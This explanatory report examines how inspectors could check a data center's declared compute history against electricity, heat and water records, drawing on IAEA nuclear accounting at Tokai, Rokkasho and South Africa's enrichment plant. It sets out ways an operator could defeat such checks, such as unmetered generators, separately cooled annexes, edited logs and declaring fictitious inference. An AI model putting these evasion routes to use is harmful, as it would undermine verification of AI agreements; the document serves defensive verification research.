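# Checking a Data Center's Declared History Against Its Power, Cooling and Compute Records

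## What records does a data center keep, and why must they agree?

A data center is a building that houses computers in bulk, together with the electrical and cooling plant that keeps them running. Developers train the largest AI models in data centers with thousands of specialised chips, and several proposals for international agreements on AI would limit what operators may do with those chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²². (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. The total number of them is the usual measure of a training run's size.)

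Suppose a data center's operator declares that its chips spent all of last year serving users. An outside inspector checking this claim arrives in January and asks whether the chips also trained a large model for two months in the spring. Nothing in the machine room will answer that question, because the operator can copy a trained model onto a drive, take it elsewhere and delete the logs, and the chips look the same afterwards. The inspector has to rely on records, most of which the operator kept and could have changed.

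Falsifying a data center's records convincingly takes some work, because the records describe one physical process. Chips need electricity to compute. Almost all of that electricity becomes heat, which the cooling plant has to move outdoors, in many facilities by evaporating water. A false entry for one of these quantities should contradict the entries for the others.

### Training, inference and utilisation

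Training sets a model's internal numbers by processing large amounts of data. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both run on the same chips and consist of basic arithmetic. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it hard to tell a large training run from other AI work at the chip level.

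The amount of arithmetic a chip does depends on its utilisation, the share of its theoretical peak speed that it reaches. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, peaks at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a range for utilisation from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, the hardware and how engineers have written the software. At 40 percent utilisation, a thousand H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days, so two months in the spring is more than enough time.

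Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later, so the chips perform more operations than the model strictly requires. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The operator may have honestly left out the repeated operations. But the extra 50 percent could also be other work, so a useful declaration has to state which operations it counts.

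### The path of one kilowatt-hour

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that one H100, including its share of the surrounding server, uses roughly a kilowatt-hour in an hour of work. That energy enters the site at the grid connection, where the electricity company's meter records it for billing. Transformers then step the voltage down and lose a little of the energy as heat. The energy next passes through the backup batteries, which carry the load through an outage until generators start. The batteries lose some more energy and can also store it, so the energy entering them in a given hour need not equal the energy leaving. A generator adds energy that never passes the grid meter, but that energy can be traced through fuel deliveries and running hours.

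Distribution units, often metered, pass the power to the racks, and a power supply inside every server converts it to the low voltage that chips need. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and a server with eight of them at 10.2 kilowatts, so the AI chips account for little more than half of the server's rated draw. Processors, memory, fans and conversion losses take the rest. Parshall estimates that cooling adds 60 percent to the server load, within a range of 30 to 110 percent. On those figures, about 0.63 of each kilowatt-hour the facility draws reaches the servers, and perhaps 0.34 reaches the AI chips. Parshall's estimate is for small clusters with ordinary air conditioning, and a large purpose-built facility spends a smaller share of its power on cooling.

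Inside the chip, the electricity switches transistors and turns into heat. No meaningful amount of energy stays in the answer or the trained model. Air or liquid coolant carries the heat to a heat exchanger, which transfers it to another water loop without mixing the two fluids. A kilowatt-hour warms 86 litres of water by 10 °C, so anyone who knows the loop's flow rate and the water temperature on either side of the exchanger can calculate the heat.

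Outdoors, the heat leaves through either a cooling tower or a dry cooler. A cooling tower evaporates some of the water, and evaporating about 1.5 litres removes one kilowatt-hour of heat. Real towers use more water, partly because operators drain and replace it before minerals build up. Baker and colleagues cite an average of 1.8 to 2.9 litres per kilowatt-hour. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans that blow outside air across a coil, and consumes no water. Some sites also run chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, and the electricity that drives them ends up as heat too.

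Four records come out of this journey, and they do not all sit in the same hands.

| Record | What it consists of | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity drawn | Kilowatt-hours at the grid connection and at meters further in; generator fuel and running hours | The electricity company holds the billing readings; the operator holds the rest |
| Heat rejected | Coolant flow, and temperatures on either side of the heat exchangers | The operator |
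| Water consumed | Litres added to the cooling towers and litres drained from them | The water company, for purchased water; the operator, for wells and drains |
| Computation declared | Job schedules, chip counters, training logs and the totals that the operator derives from them | The operator, or a customer who rents the chips |

The records most useful to an inspector are those with a copy held outside the data center. Ordinarily only electricity and water records have one. Heat records normally do not, and a site with dry coolers has no useful water record. An outside copy's usefulness also depends on the company that holds it. Under an agreement between states, the suspected violator may be a government that also owns the electricity company. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the chips' own counters read silicon under the operator's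 control.

### Why the physical records agree more closely than the compute record

Energy does not disappear, so over any stretch of time

energy in = energy out + increase in stored energy.

An energy balance is this sum calculated from actual readings. It covers a chosen balance period, such as a month, and a chosen balance area, the part of the facility that the meters enclose. The difference between the two sides is the residual. (Nuclear inspectors use a similar difference between their books and their measurements, called material unaccounted for, or MUF.) Parshall applies the same principle to the electricity grid, where the upstream meter's reading must equal the sum of the downstream readings plus losses. Any further surplus upstream points to an unmetered load.

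Some residual is normal because instruments are imperfect. Random error, such as small fluctuations in a temperature sensor's readings, shrinks when someone averages many readings. Averaging does not reduce systematic error, such as that of a flow meter that reads 1 percent high all year. Parshall estimates that a facility able to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in two years would draw 32 megawatts on average, or about 280 gigawatt-hours a year. At that facility, the flow meter's error would overstate the year's heat by about 2.8 gigawatt-hours.

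Even so, electricity and heat are two measurements of nearly the same thing. Water is a looser third, since the amount that evaporates for a given quantity of heat varies with the weather and with the way the operator runs the towers. The compute record has a different sort of connection to the other three. Kimpson and colleagues write the power that a machine draws as

power = (energy per operation × operations per second) + overhead,

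where overhead covers idle draw, cooling and everything else that does no arithmetic. The energy per operation changes with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A megawatt-hour of electricity therefore implies a megawatt-hour of heat, less whatever the batteries have kept, but it implies no single number of FLOP.

### Omitted flows, false readings and false accounts

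If an operator used 110 gigawatt-hours last year, 10 of them for a training run it wants to hide, it has roughly three ways to make its history falsely show 100.

The data center could omit an energy flow from its records. If a gas generator with no meter supplies the extra 10 gigawatt-hours, the grid meter correctly shows 100 while the coolant carries away 110, so the electricity and heat records disagree. But this mismatch appears only if the hidden chips share the main cooling plant. If they sit in an annex with their own generator and dry cooler, both their electricity and their heat fall outside the area being measured, and the declared records agree. Comparing those records can't reveal the annex, so Baker and colleagues suggest inspections for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

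The operator could also falsify a reading, for example by drawing all 110 gigawatt-hours through the grid meter and later editing its own log down to 100. The electricity and heat records would then disagree by the same amount and in the same direction as with the secret generator, so an inspector cannot tell from the residual alone which of the two happened. The inspector can find out by comparing the operator's log with the electricity company's copy, which will match if the power came from a generator and differ if someone edited the log. If the operator also edits the heat log to agree with the electricity log, the water consumption will look too high for the recorded heat.

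The operator's remaining option is to leave every physical record unaltered and lie about what the chips computed. Electricity and heat are both 110, water use is consistent with them, and the operator attributes the full 110 to inference. If the declared inference should have taken only 100, the electricity record conflicts with the declared computation. This conflict is inconclusive, because the operator can reply that its inference ran inefficiently last year, which may be true.

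In a bolder version of this lie, the operator declares inference that never took place and uses the energy it would have needed for training, so the records don't conflict. Kimpson and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the meter is trustworthy and that the declared work really ran, and they note that a power meter alone cannot confirm the second assumption. The inspector needs a separate check for that, such as re-execution, which means rerunning a sample of the declared work under observation. Inventing inference is the obvious lie for the operator in the opening example, who admits to a busy year and lies only about what the chips were doing.

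### Energy in the proposals for AI agreements

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes an early proposal to use energy to check on AI. Wasil, Reed and colleagues list energy monitoring among the methods that one country could use on another without permission, either through grid data obtained by espionage or through devices that measure grid activity. They propose converting the energy that reaches a site into an approximate number of FLOP. They expect such coarse measurements to catch only large violations, and note that a country could evade them by masking the data center's consumption or building it inside a power plant. The method uses only the electricity record. The paper treats infrared imaging, which detects heat, as a separate tool for finding concealed sites.

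Later the same year, Scher and Thiergart described two separate checks that are closer to bookkeeping, one on what the chips did and one on how many there are. Under what they call compute accounting, an operator keeps a registry of everything its chips did, the inspector verifies a large part of it by re-execution or other means, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Power accounting compares the expected power draw of the declared chips with the actual draw to reveal undeclared chips. They warn that power accounting becomes difficult where a site mixes old chips with new, or AI chips with other kinds.

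Baker and colleagues propose three ways to verify that declared work accounts for nearly all the use of known clusters. An inspector could count the hours that chips were active and check whether the declared work, run efficiently, would have filled them. The inspector could also calculate the total number of operations from measured power and an estimate of operations per unit of energy, then compare that total with the declaration. Or the inspector could compare the pattern of power draw over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce. For counting chip-hours, they suggest electricity meters on the distribution unit that feeds each server. They prefer to measure close to the chips rather than at the edge of the building, where the power used by every fan and pump inside would have to be subtracted. They concede, though, that a few standard meters could cover a whole building,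 while chip-level measurement might need thousands of devices and changes to the servers.

Their scheme addresses heat in a footnote, which suggests a sanity check of the measured power against the cooling equipment, the electrical equipment and the heat emissions. Water appears only in a table of the resources that AI consumes, with a note that some data centers use a lot of it and others do not. The heat footnote seems to be the closest any of these proposals comes to a full balance, but it doesn't specify a balance period, a tolerance or a procedure.

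Later work has not filled the gap. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists tamper-detecting power meters among the devices that operators could fit to existing hardware, but notes that the meters cannot show what was computed. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals. Five include power-consumption monitoring, which they class as a way to find hidden facilities, not to check declared ones. Three include re-execution of declared work, and only two include both. Parshall's grid accounts also address completeness, meaning whether inspectors know of all the chips. Parshall assumes that some other regime will establish correctness, meaning whether the known chips did what the operator declared. Parshall suggests that combining grid accounts with power monitoring inside a declared facility could tightly limit hidden computation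 there, but leaves that combination to future work.

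## How do nuclear inspectors account for missing material?

The proposals for AI agreements leave open the balance period, the tolerance and the procedure, all of which nuclear inspectors had to settle decades ago. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) dates the first international inspection of a reprocessing plant to 1969. Such a plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or a bomb. The operator declares how much plutonium came in and went out, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have to judge whether any is missing.

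### The balance and its error

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines material unaccounted for as

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory.

The first three terms give the amount that should be present according to the books. The last is the amount the operator measures at the end of the period. Suppose a small plant starts the year with 30 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and sends out 190 kg, including waste. The books then show 40 kg. If the operator measures 38 kg, MUF is 2 kg.

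At a site that stores only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. A plant that handles powders and liquids will almost never get zero, because every weighing and chemical analysis is slightly off. MUF can even be negative, meaning the plant appears to have gained plutonium. The inspector therefore needs to know how large a MUF could result from measurement error alone.

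The usual yardstick is the standard deviation, written σ, which gives the typical size of an error. Suppose each of the four terms in the example has a standard deviation of 1 kg, and the errors are independent of one another. Some of them will cancel, so they combine through their squares:

σ of MUF = √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 kg.

So the plant's MUF of 2 kg is one standard deviation from zero. If errors follow the usual bell curve, an honestly run plant's MUF would be at least that far from zero in about one year out of three.

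Random and systematic errors contribute very differently to these totals. Say the 200 kg of receipts arrived in 200 cans of 1 kg each, and the scale has a random error of 1 percent on each can. Over 200 cans those errors mostly cancel and add only 0.14 kg to the uncertainty of the total. If the scale's calibration is also uncertain by 0.5 percent, that error is the same for every can and adds a full 1 kg. Weighing the shipments on the same scale would help, since the receipts and the shipments would then be wrong in the same direction and the subtraction would remove most of the error. (The calculation above assumes separate scales.)

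### Setting the alarm

An inspector who raised an alarm at every positive MUF would suspect honest operators half the time. The inspector therefore chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate in advance and sets the threshold to match. On a bell curve, 5 percent of outcomes lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, so a false-alarm rate of 5 percent puts the threshold at 1.645σ, or 3.3 kg in the example.

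If the operator secretly removes exactly 3.3 kg, MUF will average 3.3 kg, but measurement error will push it below the threshold half the time. The inspector has only an even chance of noticing. For a 95 percent chance, the loss has to lift the average another 1.645σ above the threshold:

loss detected 95 percent of the time = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ.

In the example, that comes to 6.6 kg. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) uses the rounded figure of 3.3. For any loss L and threshold of k standard deviations, the chance of detection is Φ(L/σ − k), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x standard deviations.

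A lower false-alarm rate makes the test less sensitive, as these figures for the example plant show.

| False-alarm rate | Alarm threshold | Loss detected 95 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.64σ = 3.3 kg | 3.29σ = 6.6 kg |
| 1 percent | 2.33σ = 4.7 kg | 3.97σ = 7.9 kg |
| 0.1 percent | 3.09σ = 6.2 kg | 4.74σ = 9.5 kg |

The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary put the usual false alarm rate at 5 percent or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1 percent as an example. Both editions explain that the rate is low because each false alarm creates work. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, argues for a higher rate. Lyman reasons that people accept false alarms at airport security and should accept more of them where a bomb's worth of plutonium could be missing.

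The calculation also assumes that σ is known, but the IAEA has to estimate it from earlier inspections at which the operator and the inspector measured the same items. In simulations by Burr and colleagues, two past inspections with two shared items each gave an estimate that was probably too imprecise to be useful. Three to five inspections with ten shared items each, which they consider affordable, gave a much better estimate. A new inspection scheme would have no earlier inspections from which to estimate σ.

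### How much matters, and how soon

The IAEA's benchmark for a serious loss is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium that would need further enrichment before use in a weapon. These figures allow for material lost in manufacturing, so they are not the physical minimum for a bomb. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the example plant would probably detect a loss of 6.6 kg, which is less than a significant quantity.

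Inspectors also need to detect missing material in time. The 2001 glossary sets a goal of one month for detecting the loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months if the material is still inside used fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. These goals roughly follow the time a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts. For example, this would take one to three weeks for plutonium oxide and one to three months for plutonium in used fuel. The IAEA may allow longer where it has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities. The example plant balances its material accounts once a year, so it would miss the one-month goal for separated plutonium even though its measurements are good enough.

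### The large-plant problem

Measurement error tends to grow with the amount of material a plant handles, while a significant quantity stays at 8 kg. The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, has a design capacity of 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, from which it could recover up to 8 tonnes of plutonium, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). The IAEA's expected error for closing a balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant, expressed as one standard deviation, is 1 percent. For 8 tonnes, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A loss would have to reach 3.29 × 80 = 263 kg for inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it from an annual balance.

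Lyman cites a similar estimate of 246 kg, which Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1990. To detect 8 kg with the same confidence, the plant would need a standard deviation of 2.4 kg, or 0.03 percent of a year's plutonium. In their report on the inspection system at Rokkasho, Ehinger and Johnson concede that the available measurements would never be sensitive enough to detect the loss of a significant quantity statistically.

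The IAEA once had a more modest goal, calculated from the 3.29σ formula, but dropped the term from its 1991 criteria. Some observers saw this as a tightening of standards, while Lyman suspects that it also hid how poorly the method performed. The unchanged 1 percent figure is weak evidence that measurements had barely improved since 1990, though Lyman considers it the best sign of this. The 2022 glossary still lists 1 percent, but explains that the IAEA set these values in the 1970s as a level that plants should be able to achieve, so they don't show what the best plants achieve now.

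### Plutonium in the glove boxes at Tokai

A discrepancy of many significant quantities can have an innocent cause. At Tokai, also in Japan, a factory that opened in 1988 made reactor fuel from plutonium powder. Its staff handled the powder in glove boxes, sealed chambers with gloves built into the walls. Some of the powder stuck to the equipment and collected in cracks and corners. This leftover material is called holdup.

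Lyman recounts that the operator noticed the problem early and worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on instruments to measure the holdup without opening the boxes. By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg. The instruments had an uncertainty of about 15 percent, or about 10 kg of the 69 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the boxes, the readings could not rule out that 8 kg had left the building.

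The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the glove boxes open and recover the material. The operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the discrepancy public in 1994. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reported that officials then confirmed the plutonium had built up as dust in 17 glove boxes. "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line," a spokesman for the operator said. Removing the old boxes, cleaning them out and installing new ones cost $100 million. In November 1996 the operator announced that MUF was below 10 kg, which could still have exceeded a significant quantity.

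The affair also had political consequences. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*, a critic named Takagi called diversion to weapons unlikely, but warned that other countries might suspect it if the IAEA could not locate the plutonium. North Korea was itself under pressure to account for its plutonium, and in a June 1994 interview reproduced in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/452* (1994), a North Korean spokesman accused the agency of partiality for not questioning the discovery. He also disputed the agency's claim that it had already known about the holdup.

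A separate reprocessing plant at Tokai later reported a larger gap. The plant had measured 206 kg less extracted plutonium since it began operating than the used fuel was estimated to contain on arrival, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). Lyman puts the shortfall at nearly 3 percent of all the plutonium the plant had processed. A few months later, Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the fuel's metal casings and 29 kg to radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

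### Smaller areas, shorter periods and running totals

Putting less material in each balance can reduce the error. A plant with two parallel production lines can keep separate books for each, which halves the throughput each MUF covers. Separate areas also keep poorly measured material out of the other balances. The IAEA expects an error of 1 percent at a plutonium reprocessing plant but 4 percent for stored scrap and 25 percent for stored waste, so a single balance over all three would hide losses that a balance over the main process might reveal. However, every new boundary needs its own measurements.

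Shorter balance periods have a similar effect. At full capacity, Rokkasho would process about 220 kg of plutonium in ten days. One percent of that is 2.2 kg, and 3.29 times 2.2 kg is 7.2 kg, just under a significant quantity. Inspectors there adopted a roughly ten-day schedule for checks, though Ehinger and Johnson say this was because the plant's sampling system was slow and more frequent checks needed fewer samples each time.

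The calculation makes the method look better than it is, because it leaves out the error in measuring what is inside the plant at each check. Lyman notes that a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so frequent checks have to estimate the plutonium in pipes and vessels while the plant runs. Rokkasho's operator built scale models of some equipment to develop ways of making those estimates. Frequent checks also produce more false alarms, nearly two a year if each check has a 5 percent false-alarm rate. They are also poor at detecting slow losses, since someone who removed 8 kg over a year would take only about 0.2 kg every ten days, a tenth of the standard deviation.

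To detect slow losses, inspectors add up MUF over successive periods. Each period's closing inventory is the next one's opening inventory, so errors in measuring it cancel out of the running total. Random errors in the flows partly cancel too. If all the error at Rokkasho were random from one ten-day period to the next, the standard deviation for a year would be about 13 kg, and inspectors would detect a loss of 44 kg 95 percent of the time. If all of it were systematic, the loss they could detect that reliably would go back up to 263 kg. A real plant has both kinds of error, and a calibration error that lasts all year hides more loss than a noisy instrument does because it adds up instead of partly canceling.

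A refinement called a cumulative-sum test adds up evidence of a loss over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) applied such a test to simulated shipments, each described by two kinds of data. Across 1,000 trials, analysing both kinds together detected diversions sooner than analysing them separately, at every false-alarm rate tested. The result supports checking related records together, although the simulated shipments were much tidier than the contents of a working plant.

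An accident at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant shows that frequent accounting can fall short in practice. The operator and European inspectors had described the plant's accounting as fully operational in 2001. Lyman reports that a broken pipe later leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and that nobody noticed for eight months. The accounting staff did find the first sign of trouble, in March 2005, before the plant's safety instruments did.

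### Checking the operator's figures

All these tests use the operator's own numbers, which may be false. The IAEA distinguishes two ways an operator can hide a theft of plutonium. In "diversion into MUF", the operator keeps accurate books and hopes that the loss will pass for measurement error. In "diversion into D", the operator leaves the missing plutonium on the books. D stands for the difference between the operator's figures and the inspector's. The inspector can detect this second method only by measuring the containers.

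Suppose the example plant's closing inventory consists of 38 cans that should each hold 1 kg, and the operator has emptied eight of them. The IAEA's sampling formula shows that opening ten cans at random gives at least a 90 percent chance of finding an empty one. A more careful thief might take a fifth of the plutonium from every can. The inspector then compares the declared and measured contents of the ten cans, finds an average shortfall of 0.2 kg and multiplies by 38:

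D = number of cans × average difference = 38 × 0.2 = 7.6 kg.

With the inspector's figure for the closing inventory, MUF rises from 2 kg to 9.6 kg.

An operator can also hide a loss in records that are hard to check. The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries such as discarded waste, which an operator could inflate until MUF is too small to raise suspicion. Inspectors therefore have to verify these entries too.

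Inspectors rely on seals and cameras where measurement is too weak. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since its last measurement, and a camera shows whether anything left by an unusual route. Rokkasho has about 70 camera systems, more than 50 measurement and monitoring systems, and an on-site laboratory where inspectors analyse samples. Most of the equipment originally had few features to prove that its data were genuine, and Ehinger and Johnson report that adding them later raised the cost considerably. They advise that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have their own instruments wherever possible.

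The number of records gave inspectors some protection against falsification. At a small German reprocessing plant that ran from 1971 to 1990, they copied readings from the paper charts of 25 tanks. The charts belonged to the operator and nobody had authenticated them, but Ehinger and Johnson found them useful for settling discrepancies because falsifying many charts consistently by hand would have taken great effort. Altering many digital logs consistently takes less effort.

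### What does not carry over to energy

The missing plutonium at Tokai was eventually accounted for because it was still inside the glove boxes. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2004, when Japan's national accounts included 11.8 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF). According to CNIC's *Japan’s Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, most of it was stuck to equipment in glove boxes, and the operators measured it once they had suitable instruments and then added it back to the accounts.

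Nobody can recover a data center's energy in this way once the cooling plant has released it outdoors. Apart from the energy held in the batteries and cooling water, a data center has no inventory at the start or end of a period, so the balance compares one past flow with another. If the electricity and heat records for May disagree by 5 percent, an inspector who arrives in January cannot measure either flow again. The inspector can test whether the meters still read correctly, if they are the same meters and nobody has adjusted them. But an equivalent of D for May requires a second reading taken in May, such as the electricity company's.

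The lack of an inventory does have advantages. Energy leaves no holdup to accumulate from year to year, and an operator can close an energy balance every hour without stopping or cleaning anything. Short balance periods, which are difficult at Rokkasho, would take almost no effort at a data center with suitable meters.

The larger difference is what a discrepancy means. Nuclear inspectors fear missing plutonium itself, so they can state a significant quantity in kilograms and compare it directly with MUF. A forbidden training run need not leave any energy unaccounted for, since the operator can declare it as other work. A significant quantity for AI would have to be an amount of computation, and a balance in kilowatt-hours could test for it only by converting energy into operations, though the energy used per operation varies. Inspectors can still count the chips afterwards, but they have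 to rely on operating records to learn what the chips computed, as nuclear inspectors partly did when they examined South Africa's past uranium enrichment.

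## Have energy records been used to check a declared history before?

In the early 1990s, the IAEA used electricity records, among other sources, to check South Africa's account of its nuclear material. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, in July 1991. That October it gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material, including a stock of highly enriched uranium. The agency's member states had asked it to verify that the inventory was complete, so inspectors had to work out how much uranium South Africa had enriched since the mid-1970s. By then the plant that made the highly enriched uranium had closed, and workers were dismantling it.

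### The uranium balance at the pilot plant

Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a product with a higher concentration of uranium-235 and a much larger quantity of depleted uranium, called tails. South Africa's pilot plant, near Pretoria, started up in stages from the end of 1974 and produced highly enriched uranium from January 1978 to November 1989.

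According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), South Africa first offered only the plant's operating records. The inspectors considered these insufficient and also obtained the plant's accounts, electricity consumption and past MUF figures. The rules required operators to keep records for only five years, but many of these went back to the mid-1970s, although the electricity data began in 1980. The team checked records at random and examined in detail the periods when production had fluctuated. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of interviews from an American government laboratory, one inspector recalls recreating 15 years of operations with hand calculators.

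The team drew up a balance for uranium-235 alone. Apart from losses, the amount in the feed should equal the total in the products and tails. The balance had an "apparent discrepancy". The IAEA did not publish its size but suggested that poor measurement might explain it. The operator had measured its enriched product carefully but had no formal programme for controlling measurements of the tails, a material the plant's managers considered nearly worthless.

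Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, later reconstructed the error from figures that South African officials had released and an estimate of the tails from other sources. The plant had produced 370,643 kg of tails with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456 percent, give or take 0.071 percentage points (one standard deviation). The uncertainty in the uranium-235 was therefore

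σ = 370,643 kg × 0.00071 = 263 kg.

The operator said that two standard deviations, or 526 kg, was more than five times the actual discrepancy. From this Cochran inferred that the stock was probably 88 to 105 kg short, enough for about two bombs. But 105 kg is only 0.4 standard deviations, and measurement error alone would produce a gap at least that large about 70 percent of the time. A loss would have had to reach 3.29 standard deviations, or about 865 kg, for inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it. Cochran estimates that all the plant's weapons-grade output contained only 758 kg of uranium-235, so inspectors using the material balance could hardly have detected the theft of all of it.

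### How electricity limits enrichment

The two isotopes of uranium behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so the plant separated them by their small difference in mass. It spun uranium gas, mixed with hydrogen, through narrow tubes in which the heavier molecules drifted outward. Each pass enriched the gas only slightly, so machinery had to drive it through many stages, which took a great deal of electricity.

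Engineers measure the output of such a plant in separative work units, which combine the amount of material with the degree of separation:

separative work = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)].

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. With tails at 0.456 percent, Cochran's figures imply about 158 units for each kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium. If a plant needed 3,000 kilowatt-hours per unit, an illustrative round number, that kilogram would take about 474,000 kilowatt-hours. An inspector who knew the plant's best efficiency could calculate the electricity needed per kilogram, then divide the plant's electricity use for the year by it to find the most enriched uranium the plant could have produced.

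This limit is loose because the conversion depends on how the operator ran the plant. Cochran reports that the tails varied between 0.2 and 0.6 percent uranium-235. At 0.2 percent, a kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes about 227 units of separative work and 176 kg of feed. At 0.6 percent, it takes 141 units and 805 kg. An operator could therefore get 60 percent more product from the same electricity by raising the tails from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, but the plant would use over seven times as much natural uranium. The electricity record would not reveal this change, but a reliable register of feed would.

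The electricity used also does not show what the plant made. The separative work needed for one kilogram of bomb material could instead produce about 53 kg of reactor fuel at 3.25 percent enrichment. The pilot plant switched to making reactor fuel from June to December 1986.

The plant used some of its electricity without yielding any product. Stumpf (1995), who headed the state corporation that operated the plant, recounts that a runaway reaction between the uranium gas and the hydrogen stopped production in August 1979. The plant restarted in April 1980, but operators withdrew no highly enriched uranium until July 1981, because after a shutdown the stages need time to build up the full difference in enrichment from one end of the plant to the other. An inspector who assumed that the plant produced at its average rate during those 15 months would have accused South Africa of hiding more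 than 100 kg of highly enriched uranium.

### What the inspectors concluded from the records

The IAEA team compared electricity consumption with records of which parts of the plant were available, how they were operating, and what went in and came out. It found the records consistent with one another and with the declared production of enriched uranium over the plant's lifetime.

Electricity records are especially useful for testing a declared shutdown. If an operator secretly ran a plant for six months while declaring it idle, its consumption for those months would be far too high. Small amounts of extra production spread over many years would be harder to find. Sokolski's essay collection *Nuclear Weapons Materials Gone Missing* (2014) puts the uranium in each South African bomb at 55 kg. Producing that much would have taken about 6 percent of the separative work that Cochran estimates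 for the plant's whole life, so to detect one extra bomb's worth, the inspectors would have had to estimate the plant's efficiency to within about 6 percent or better. The IAEA published neither the electricity figures nor the tolerance it applied, so nobody outside the agency can tell how much secret production its comparison could have missed.

The electricity data also missed the most important period. The record began after South Africa had enriched the uranium for its first bomb with a uranium core, which it completed in November 1979.

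All these records came from South Africa, so their consistency was weak evidence unless they were genuine. The inspectors couldn't take the archive out of the country, but they got permission to take samples out. Agencies from several countries, including the FBI, dated the paper records from materials such as the ink and reached the same result. According to PNNL, the inspector who had worked through the records never doubted them, because the people who kept them had individual habits that seemed impossible to fake.

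### Bombs that the balance did not reveal

The 1992 report found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete and did not mention a weapons programme. On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it signed the inspection agreement. The country had completed six bombs and made the uranium core for a seventh.

The announcement did not contradict the material balance. Workers had melted down the uranium from the bombs and returned it to the state corporation, which included it in the declared stock. The accounts could therefore be right about the amount of uranium even though South Africa had concealed its purpose. Inspectors had visited the test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1992, where their hosts showed them a corrugated metal building and said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. It was very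 probably the corrugated iron shed that Stumpf says South Africa put up over one of the site's two test shafts in 1987.

The amount of uranium had already made some inspectors suspicious. Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, says in the PNNL interviews that South Africa had far more than its research reactor could have needed. Cochran estimates that the fuel the plant made for the reactor contained about 36 kg of uranium-235, while the stock of highly enriched uranium contained about 662 kg. A correct total can raise doubts about a declared purpose if inspectors know roughly how much that purpose requires.

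After the announcement, the inspectors examined many thousands more records, including technical reports on chemical losses specific to the plant. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that explanations from the operator and a closer look at particular periods had substantially reduced the discrepancy. The team also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and found the result consistent with the amount declared. This estimate addressed undeclared production more directly than the uranium balance did, because a plant that could have made much more than its operator declared could have produced a hidden stock.

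In Sokolski's collection, Lieberman, a former US government nonproliferation specialist, is puzzled that the IAEA reached this conclusion without complete measurements of the tails. She writes that South Africa later had to weigh and analyse about 600 cylinders, which contained much more of the material than the inspectors had estimated, and she still asks whether they accounted for all of it. In 1992, the CIA had questioned the declaration, while the State Department's intelligence analysts argued that the evidence was too ambiguous to support an accusation of cheating. Those analysts had heard that South Africa kept poor records of its output, but the inspectors who read the operating records found them very detailed.

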